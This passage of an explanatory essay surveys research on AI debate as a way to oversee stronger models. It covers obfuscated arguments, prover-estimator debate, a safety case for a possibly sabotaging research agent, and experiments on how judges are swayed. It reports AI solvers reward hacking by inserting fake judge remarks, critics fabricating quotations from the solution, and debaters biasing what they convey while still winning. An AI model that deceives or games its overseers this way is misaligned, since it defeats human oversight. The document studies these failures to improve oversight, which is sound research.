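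A judge also has to see why an exposed premise matters. The manager had an easy task, because anyone can see that two people who save an hour apart aren't saving at the same time. Suppose Alice had instead admitted the gap and argued that customers almost never save at the same moment. The debaters could spend another round on how often it happens, but the manager would still have to decide how much lost data is too much, and no file contains that answer. Barnes told Filan that even if researchers prove how the game will unfold, they must still find out whether people make the right decision at the end. Finding that out requires experiments with judges. After earlier recruits proved inattentive, her team accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

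Writing arguments at the same time removes the advantage of speaking first, but the judge's question can still set the framework. If the manager asks, "Has the program passed enough tests?", both sides will probably argue about the number. The debaters can also influence what else a judge comes to believe, even when the debate ends correctly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Bob could win honestly while drawing all his examples from one engineer's work, which would give the manager the false impression that this engineer is careless. Alice has little reason to correct that impression, because it doesn't affect who wins. In Holland and colleagues' model, a debater can bias its statements slightly without losing, and the information it conveys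 this way about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a mathematical result about what a debater could do, and doesn't show that language models do it.

Barnes and colleagues identified a flaw in their own rule on concessions. When a debate ends with no challenged objections, they tell the judge to assume that each conceded objection is one the judge would probably have accepted, and that there are no obvious good objections to anything else. But debaters may concede for tactical reasons. Suppose Bob is right and has a 90% chance of winning, and Alice raises an objection that the judge would uphold only 20% of the time. If Bob challenges it and it becomes the next topic, Alice's chance of winning rises from 10% to 20%, so she has good reason to raise it, and Bob's falls to 80%. If he concedes it and argues that it doesn't matter much, his chance might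 be 85%. So he concedes, and the judge wrongly assumes that the objection was probably good.

The second half of the instruction matters more for unstated premises. If nobody objects to the step from "passed" to "safe", the judge is to assume that there was no obvious objection. That is reasonable only when the opponent is well informed and eager to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a protocol in which the judge sees no opponent's arguments, and the judge's instructions put the burden of proof on the solution instead. A solution to a mathematics problem may take for granted what a typical undergraduate learns, but the judge must reject it if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. This rule catches only premises that the solution mentions, so it would miss the premise about coverage.

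An opponent may also deliberately hold back an objection. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater, describes AI critics that kept their best objection for the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. American school debates forbid new arguments in the closing speeches to prevent this. In the discussion below the post, another former debater suggests that AI debaters should have to raise an objection at the first opportunity or lose the right to it. This would stop debaters from saving objections for the end, but a debater who first thought of simultaneous users in the last round couldn't mention them. Letting either side accept a penalty in exchange for one more round seems better, because Bob could then raise the objection late and Alice could still answer it.

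## When no debater can find the false premise

Rules that make debaters defend each step help only if the honest debater knows which step to attack. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments containing a false step that neither debater can locate, even if both know that the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose Alice defends the release by dividing the program into 100 components and claiming, for each one, that it never loses data. Bob has seen many programs built like this and is sure that one of the components does lose data, but he can't tell which. If Alice had left a premise unstated, Bob could ask what she was assuming. But she has already listed her premises, and Bob needs to find out which one is false. Asking people to state everything they assume can even make this problem worse, because it makes their arguments longer.

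### A number that must have factors

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover primes from a product of this size, but a computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime. One simple test is to divide 2^(*n*−1) by *n*, which leaves a remainder of 1 if *n* is an odd prime. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 isn't prime without revealing that it is 7 × 13.

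A dishonest debater who wants to deny that RSA-2048 has prime factors picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

The honest debater knows from a test that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which. A debater who could always identify the false one could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times, until only one candidate remained.

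The example needs a small correction. One of the two primes is below the number's square root and the other is above it, so if *X* is below the square root, the second claim is certainly false. Limiting both claims to factors up to the square root restores the difficulty, because exactly one of the primes is in that range.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. Their physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had been studying, and the honest debater had no similar explanation.

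### What spot checks can find

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be true, and the conclusion is true only if all of them are. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the conclusion is probably false even though each step is almost certain.

The chance that all 100 steps are true changes if the steps are not independent. If exactly one is false and nobody knows which, each is still 99% likely to be true, but the chance that all of them are true is zero. If they are all true or all false together, that chance is 99%. Bob's doubts about Alice's components are not independent either, so he can't express them by rating each component separately. Barnes and Christiano's rules partly allow for this by letting a debater give probabilities that depend on earlier answers. For example, an honest debater can say that if RSA-2048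 has no factor below *X*, the chance that it has none above *X* is zero. This makes the probabilities consistent but doesn't show which claim is false.

The judge could check some steps at random. If one of 100 steps is false, checking ten finds it 10% of the time, and the judge would have to check 90 to find it 90% of the time. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After ten checks that find nothing wrong, the probability that it is sound rises only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

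Debaters were supposed to make random checking unnecessary by going straight to the mistake. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, analyses how much work this would save. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person can follow each step only after the system breaks it into 1,000 simpler ones. The full explanation then has a million steps. If the opponent knows which of the original steps is wrong, the debate needs only about 2,000 steps, the original 1,000 and the 1,000 inside the disputed one. If the opponent doesn't know, someone may have to go through the simpler steps inside all 1,000 original ones.

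### Why an honest argument can look the same

In both cases the judge sees an argument too long to check in full. One debater says that a mistake is unlikely, and Bob says that there must be one but can't point to it. A dishonest Bob can say this about a sound argument as easily as an honest Bob can say it about a bad one. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step of the sound one is true and so is almost every step of the bad one.

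Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led its author to the conclusion, but so does much honest explanation. For example, an expert who relies on intuition has to find different steps for a layperson. Length doesn't distinguish the two either. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, each had around 30 claims before they had expanded even half of it. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about the final claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

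In the discussion below their post, a reader suggested debating whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. Bob may be right that programs built like Alice's usually lose data somewhere, but if he knows this only from experience, the manager judging the debate can't check it.

Another reader proposed that both sides write out their whole arguments first. This works for short arguments, but debate was meant to handle arguments too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes instead that the second debater give the first some related problems to which the second already knows the answers. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask Alice which range contains the smaller one. If she can't tell, she has no good reason to claim that a range contains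 no factor of RSA-2048. If the debate is about software, he might plant a fault in a copy of the program and ask her to find it, though a planted fault could be easier to find than a real one. According to the post, the general idea works for some problems and fails for others.

### Betting on the subclaims

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which a debater can win without finding the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities:

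1. Alice makes her claim, and Bob says how likely it is to be true. Alice receives a small payment that is larger, on average, the more Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A fixed rule works out what these new probabilities imply about the claim, and the players settle a bet on the difference.
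5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the players settle a final bet on the verdict.

On average, each bet pays Alice

*s* × (*p*_new − *p*_old)

where *p*_old is the probability Bob gave earlier, and *p*_new is the one his later answers imply. In the final bet, *p*_new is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later bets have higher stakes.

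Take the program with one faulty component among 100. Under the earlier rules Bob would have to pick a component to attack, and 99 times out of 100 he would pick a good one and lose. Now he gives the claim that the program is safe a probability of 0. He adds that exactly one component is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 99% chance of being fine. These answers are consistent, so the first bet pays nothing. Alice then picks a component and says that 99% is too low. If the component is fine, she gains 0.01, and if it is the faulty one, she loses 0.99. Ignoring the stakes, her average gain is

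0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

so obfuscation has earned her nothing. Bob had to describe the dependence correctly, however. If he had treated the components as independent, his answers would have implied a 37% chance that the program was safe. Alice would then have won 0.37 by saying that his original 0 was too low.

### How stable an argument has to be

Now suppose that all 100 components are sound and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. Whichever component Alice picks, the judge finds it sound and she gains 0.01. That is hardly more than she averaged by lying, because Bob could deny the whole claim while being only 1% wrong about each component.

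The protocol therefore rewards honest arguments well only if they are *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the claim. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims, *z*′ a set of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and *M* the rule that computes the claim from them. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0,

P(*z*′ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim *i* implies P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε

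however the errors depend on one another. A small ρ means a robust argument. Alice's argument about the components has ρ = 100, since a 1% error on each is enough to make the conclusion wrong with certainty.

By comparison, consider the claim that most of twelve studies found a drug effective, when eight did and four didn't. To overturn the majority, Bob must cast doubt on at least two of the eight. If he picks two at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being picked, and the conclusion always changes. An error of 1/4 per study produces an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion had needed all twelve steps to be true, ρ would have been 12.

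The main theorem has two parts. Suppose the debate has *d* levels of subclaims, and Alice answers honestly, can answer every subclaim herself and has a ρ-stable argument. Then, except on a small share of questions, her average payoff is at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

whatever Bob does. The other part limits what she can earn with any strategy, honest or not. For each strategy there is a Bob, using moderately more computation than Alice, who holds her average payoff to at most

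P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. When η is small enough, Alice does best by answering correctly. This holds on average across many questions, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate.

The second part doesn't need stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her even when she is right, which makes it cautious rather than unsafe. Stability also affects how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal. With three levels of twelve subclaims, the number is on the order of 4³ = 64 if ρ is 4, and 12³ = 1,728 if every step has to hold, which is no better than picking subclaims at random.

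The result has two practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor exceeds a billion when *q* is 10, so Alice would have to divide her 100 components in stages. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its construction uses the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter.

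A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the new one limits the overall probability of an error in each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as authors.

### Objections and replies

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part had always been accepting the honest arguments that look similar. She doubted that the protocol solved her original examples. She hoped for one that could detect when debaters can quickly tell which part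 of an argument to inspect, as mathematicians often can when someone proposes a doubtful lemma.

The arithmetic supports her, since any argument that needs all of its steps, including most proofs, has a ρ equal to the number of steps. The paper suggests using a proof-checking program such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. That could cover much of science, but it would help with the release only if Alice could replace her chain of 100 components with overlapping tests, so that no single mistaken result could make an unsafe program look safe.

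Other commenters questioned the assumptions about the players and the judge. One asked what happens if Alice can hide a flaw from Bob. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model, and that a much stronger Alice might make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Another pointed out that if people predictably misjudge certain claims, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims. Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

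The 2025 version of the paper showed how to build stable arguments by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the evidence may not be independent and that the protocol can't check this. It was written by someone who doesn't work on debate, and nobody who does had checked the analysis, but the basic point is easy to verify. If three test reports are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If one engineer wrote all three with the same blind spot, the reports are wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The 2026 definition of stability avoids part of this objection by allowing errors to occur together, but a judge who counts three copies of one report as three pieces of evidence will still reach the wrong conclusion.

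Here too, the rule for combining the subclaims can contain a false premise. Each of Alice's 100 components might work perfectly by itself, and the program might lose data only when two run at once. All her subclaims would then be true and her conclusion false, however accurate Bob's probabilities are.

### Training models to play

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and they debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge.

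The models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In one transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

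Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that favour honesty in theory may not produce it through ordinary training. But their models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the results can't really show whether the incentives or the models' weakness caused the failure. A prover that can't divide a claim sensibly will fail under almost any rules. They also trained the estimator to produce accurate probabilities, instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward as the protocol requires. They acknowledge that their debates were shallow, that they didn't measure obfuscation, and that the results don't refute the theory.

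*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) supports their broader concern, arguing that research on supervising stronger systems should centre on learning. A proof that the honest side has a winning strategy doesn't show that training will find it.

Other theoretical work tries to reduce the number of human judgements a debate needs. If an argument has *d* levels and each claim splits into *q* subclaims, judging every final claim takes *q*^*d* human judgements. Li and colleagues aim to avoid most of these. In their protocol, the debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining subclaims and produce the subclaims as the debate proceeds, so nobody has to write out the whole argument first.

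### An assumption in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it was in use.

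In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues name three main assumptions about this training. The models must not avoid strategies that would earn them high rewards, human judgements must be good enough, and obfuscated arguments must not be a way to win. To explain the third, they imagine an impractically long process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a judge consider each one. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with far less work. They identify obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fall short of this, since the full process would eventually reach the false step and a debate might not.

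They ask for a mathematical proof that the chosen protocol avoids this failure, and they expected prover-estimator debate to provide one. The safety case would still need evidence that the agent's research questions have stable answers. They left the box for that evidence blank in their diagram because they weren't yet sure how to support the claim. If many questions don't have stable answers, they expect the protocol to leave those questions unanswered, which would make it less useful but not dangerous.

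Buhl and colleagues are more worried about false claims that people can defend convincingly step by step. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a prover can change what a word means from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine probability estimates with cross-examination, and they don't think their sketch could yet support a strong safety case.

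## Whether judges notice a bad premise

A debater can expose a false premise and still lose if the judge misses the point. Researchers who test debate usually score the judge's verdict rather than the reasons for it, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether judges notice unstated premises. A manager who blocks the release because she distrusts the contractor reaches the right verdict without considering what the tests cover. Another manager may notice that no test has two people saving at once, but wrongly approve the release because she thinks this rarely happens.

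*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what judges notice. The researchers deliberately put fallacies into debates, then asked the judges what they had seen.

### Fallacies in detective stories

The debates were about four short mysteries, in which a quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy go missing. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each made three speeches, setting out the facts, arguing its case and replying to the other side. The 369 participants each read one debate without seeing the original story, then chose the side they believed. They earned an extra 50 cents if they were right.

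Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, for 68 debates in all. In each altered version, one side used one of four techniques: returning repeatedly to the facts it had stated at the start ("anchoring"), writing at unnecessary length, using technical jargon, or committing a fallacy. The seven fallacies included begging the question, false dilemma and straw man. The side using the technique was right in half of the altered versions, so Liu and colleagues could tell whether a technique won votes regardless of whether that side was right.

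| Technique | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points | Judges who reported bias | Judges who named the right side | Judges who named the right technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.6% | – | – |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | 56.8% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | 49.3% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Length | 11.1 | 61.1% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| All four | 8.6 | 55.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

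The overall shift was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often people chose the side that spoke first when it used a technique (66.9% of debates) and when its opponent did (49.7%). But the first side was chosen most often, at 70.8%, when neither side used a technique. Only 72 people read those debates, so this may be chance, but it makes the size of the effect less certain.

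The evidence on fallacies alone is weak. Only 76 people read those debates, and the interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the true effect could be zero. There is also no sign that fallacies worked less well than the other techniques.

The debates also overrepresented effective bad arguments. Liu and colleagues first showed each altered version to six language models. They kept a version only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away, and had the rest rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of techniques already selected for being effective. That is a reasonable guide to debaters trained to win, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary fallacy fools people.

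For unstated premises, a more important feature of the design is that Liu and colleagues altered only one side's speeches. The model wrote the opponent's reply to the unaltered argument, so the reply couldn't point out the fallacy added later. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice a fallacy that nobody mentions. In a real debate, an opponent who saw a false dilemma could name the missing option.

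Without that help, people noticed little. Of the 76 people who read a debate with a fallacy, 53.9% reported biased arguing, compared with 48.6% of those who read an ordinary debate. Fewer than a quarter of the 76 could say which side had committed the fallacy, and only six picked the right description of the technique. The last figure probably understates how many noticed the technique, because the right description was "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern", which someone who had spotted a false dilemma might not recognise. Naming the side didn't depend on that wording, so it is the better measure.

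Across all four techniques, people who correctly named the side using one were less likely to vote for that side (47.7%, against 63.2% of the others). Noticing a technique may protect people from it. Alternatively, people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased, since Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict. People who said they were already familiar with the technique voted no differently from the rest.

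Explanations that people wrote in their own words are perhaps the best available evidence of what judges notice without prompting. Of 242 such explanations, 21 mentioned a flaw in a side's reasoning. Most discussed the case itself, especially who had the opportunity to commit the crime. In the necklace story, many of the judges who relied on opportunity suspected a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. That inference needs a premise like "nobody else could have hidden it", which is false. The real clue was the marks that another guest's pointed heels left in the carpet. In this story, 2 of the 13 judges who relied on opportunity were right, compared with 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence.

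The evidence is too weak to conclude that judges should always look for physical evidence. Judges who cited the heel marks in the necklace case had nearly solved it already, and in the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story always used the same speaking order, and some stories were much easier than others, so differences between the stories may explain part or all of this gap.

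### Beliefs that judges bring with them

Judges have unstated premises too. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because it is hard to produce with text alone. Carro and colleagues studied something similar by choosing topics on which people already held a general belief, so that roughly half of their judges began with a false one.

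One of Carro and colleagues' topics was supersonic aircraft. A judge who thinks these never existed will find it plausible that the American government was funding exploratory research in the 1970s, and implausible that it was restricting an existing market. The judge is then using a false belief as a premise, though it appears in neither debater's argument. Rahman and colleagues had sorted judges by their beliefs in a similar way in 2025, for debates about controversial claims. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so that an earlier debate couldn't influence a later verdict.

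The debaters argued about the specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed. Their arguments had to fit the corresponding general belief. For example, a debater defending the claim about an existing market had to argue as someone who accepts that supersonic aircraft flew.

People who read debates gained about 16 percentage points but finished only about nine points above those who questioned a consultant, because the consultancy group started about ten points higher. That group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

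A further experiment tested whether debate had corrected the judges' general belief or only their answer. After a debate about policy in the 1970s, the judges answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned that supersonic aircraft carried passengers should do better on this question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as the benefit carrying over, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test (*p* = 1.0). Some judges may have changed their answer but kept the belief behind the wrong one, and would then make the same mistake on the next question.

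Asking several people can improve the odds that one of them thinks of a missing premise. Weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result Carro and colleagues obtained with people. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, minorities that began with the correct belief switched to the majority's view more often than minorities that began with the false one, even when the correct minority was more confident. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. If one manager out of five has thought of simultaneous users, it may be safer to collect everyone's doubts in writing before the meeting.

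Language models gained less from debate, partly because the stronger ones had little room to improve. Before reading anything, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the right claim about 85% of the time. After debate, accuracy rose to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

### What a critic adds for a model judge

A debate can help just by supplying facts. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, an opponent could quote evidence that a dishonest consultant would have hidden. It is less clear what an opponent adds when the judge can already see all the evidence, like a manager who has all 400 test files open.

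*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debates, a critic using the same strong model also read the answer and said whether it agreed. The judge always saw the whole problem and the whole answer.

The experimenters scored judges on how well they recognised correct and incorrect answers, weighted equally. On a scale of 100, debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three pairings of strong model and judge. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 when the judge received simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, without rejecting many more right ones.

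*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes in detail two cases from these experiments that show what made the difference. In the first, the program had to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A tree here is a set of points branching from a root, and each point's subtree consists of that point and everything that branches from it.

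The proposed program treated *s* as too small only if it was less than *n*. The smallest possible total is in fact larger. It comes from a star, in which every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the others contains one, so the total is

*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1

The program therefore relied on the false premise that totals between *n* and 2*n* − 2 are possible. A judge without a critic checked the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, tabulated the results and accepted the program. It did a good deal of checking, but only on cases where the false premise caused no error. A manager who reruns the 400 tests and is reassured when they pass again makes the same mistake.

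With a critic, the judge rejected the program. The critic stated the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The judge worked out that three points give a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, traced the program on that case and found the error. It could evidently do the mathematics without the critic, but hadn't tried a total just above *n*.

In the second, less encouraging case, a program gave the right result for every *n* from 1 upwards but wrongly printed 4 when *n* was 0. The critic pointed this out. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0, though the code contained no such rule, and confidently dismissed the objection. The debate had exposed the flaw, but the judge still missed it because it didn't look at the code.

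Judges that gained nothing from debate typically did less of their own checking. The experimenters reviewed transcripts in which the judge's verdict was correct and counted how often the judge had checked the arguments itself. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and in 16% of debates where the critic spoke just once. It seems to have reported and weighed the critic's claims instead of checking them. In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of debates.

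Lack of checking may not be the whole explanation. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was also little or no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both problems occurred in the same pairings, so five pairings aren't enough to tell which of them mattered.

Judges who saw only the critic's first message did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairings the two groups gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap in the two programming pairings where the experimenters tried it, so the benefit probably doesn't come from having more to read. If the same holds for unstated premises, a single message that names the premise and gives a case where it fails would provide most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues suspect that a critic could expose a hidden causal assumption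 in a research proposal this way, but they haven't tested it.

### Critics that learn to win

These critics had no special training. Rewarding a critic for winning would encourage it to point out false premises, but also to invent them.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports what happens when a model trains in both roles. "Reward hacking" means learning to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and received the share of the reward that the solver didn't get.

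Without a critic, the judge became steadily easier to fool. It began to repeat the solver's steps and accept unjustified claims and assumptions, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver learned to insert remarks that looked as if the judge had written them, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks.

With a critic, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Its accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held steady instead of declining. One of the critic's main strategies was to point out steps the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, and these objections persuaded the judge. This is the best evidence from training that a critic can learn to expose gaps in an argument, but it comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and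 the researchers don't report how many objections identified a real gap.

The critic's other main strategy was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This seldom won. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the critic started to bluff by making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. The judge often accepted these claims. When the solver could reply, the judge focused on the mathematics again. Replies had made no difference in the experiments with untrained critics, perhaps because those critics had less practice in misleading a judge.

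In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The researchers solved this by limiting critics to 150 words, but the limit made subtle errors harder to explain.

Objections about missing premises may be especially easy to abuse. Almost every argument leaves something out, so a critic can always say "You are assuming something you haven't shown" and nearly always be right. A judge persuaded by that alone would reject good solutions along with bad ones. The judge also has to check whether the premise is false and whether the answer depends on it.

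These experiments can show only a limited amount about premises because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. Elasky and colleagues encountered the same limit in trial debates about mathematics, where models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. A judge who accepts such an answer is scored as correct whether they missed the bad reasoning or noticed it and ignored it.

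### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

If presentation sways judges so easily, one remedy is to judge a claim by checking it rather than by how convincing the argument for it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a procedure in which a person questions a single model and accepts its claim only after the claim has passed enough checks. The model's explanations can help the person decide what to look at, but they do not by themselves count toward accepting the claim.

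Each check has two numbers attached to it. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

which allows for the worst case, in which every botched check counts as a pass. The person starts with a score of 1 and divides it by *r* after each pass. A single failure ends the review with a rejection. If δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, the person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ. Running out of time also means rejection. The proof covers a model that adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

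This method works well for checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose a model claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. A reviewer can choose a random column *x* of zeros and ones, multiply *B* by *x*, multiply *A* by the result, and compare this with *C* times *x*. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half of the time, so *q* is 1/2. A false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3.1%) of passing five such checks.

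In the paper's example, allowing for human slips raises the risk of accepting a false claim after five easy checks to about 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but the example supposes that a person gets such a long calculation right only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk. The five easy checks would then be safer against false claims, but slightly more likely to reject a true one. The paper assumes these human error rates and doesn't measure them.

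Random checks, like spot checks of a long argument, can easily miss an error that occurs in only one place. Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule that breaks one of its 20 requirements, such as never booking a speaker in two rooms at once. A reviewer who checks one requirement at random each time, and makes no mistakes, needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). Checking all 20 in order would be quicker and certain to find the error.

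A more basic limit of the procedure is that the reviewer can question a premise only after the model has stated it. The guarantee for the schedule also depends on a complete list of requirements. If nobody listed wheelchair access, the schedule can pass every check and still leave a speaker unable to reach the stage.

In the release argument, a manager could rerun tests chosen at random from the 400 and see each one pass. This supports the claim that the tests pass, but not the claim that the program is safe, since an unsafe program of this kind would also pass every time. In the notation above, *q* is 1, so *r* is also 1 and the score never changes. Applied correctly, the rule would stop the manager from accepting the safety claim. But the manager can't apply it correctly without knowing that *q* is 1, which amounts to having noticed the gap in the tests.

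Checking the stated premises may mislead someone who hasn't noticed that another premise is missing. For example, confirming that all 400 tests passed can make a manager more confident about a release, even though nobody disputed that they passed.

Splitting a review into small pieces creates a similar risk. The paper describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one step will also find it harder to notice that something is missing between that step and the next.

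The paper describes no published test in which a person tried the procedure. It reports simulations in which one model questions another, but they leave out the scoring rule and so don't test the guarantee. On a set of hard science questions, the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the remaining answers. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6.1% of its answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model.

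The same pair did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of much harder questions. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's false first answers and 25.0% of its true ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, it accepted 36.9% of the false first answers and 73.5% of the true ones. A questioner who doesn't know the subject may challenge only the parts it half understands, and a missing premise is unlikely to be in those parts.

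### Noticing a gap and checking an objection

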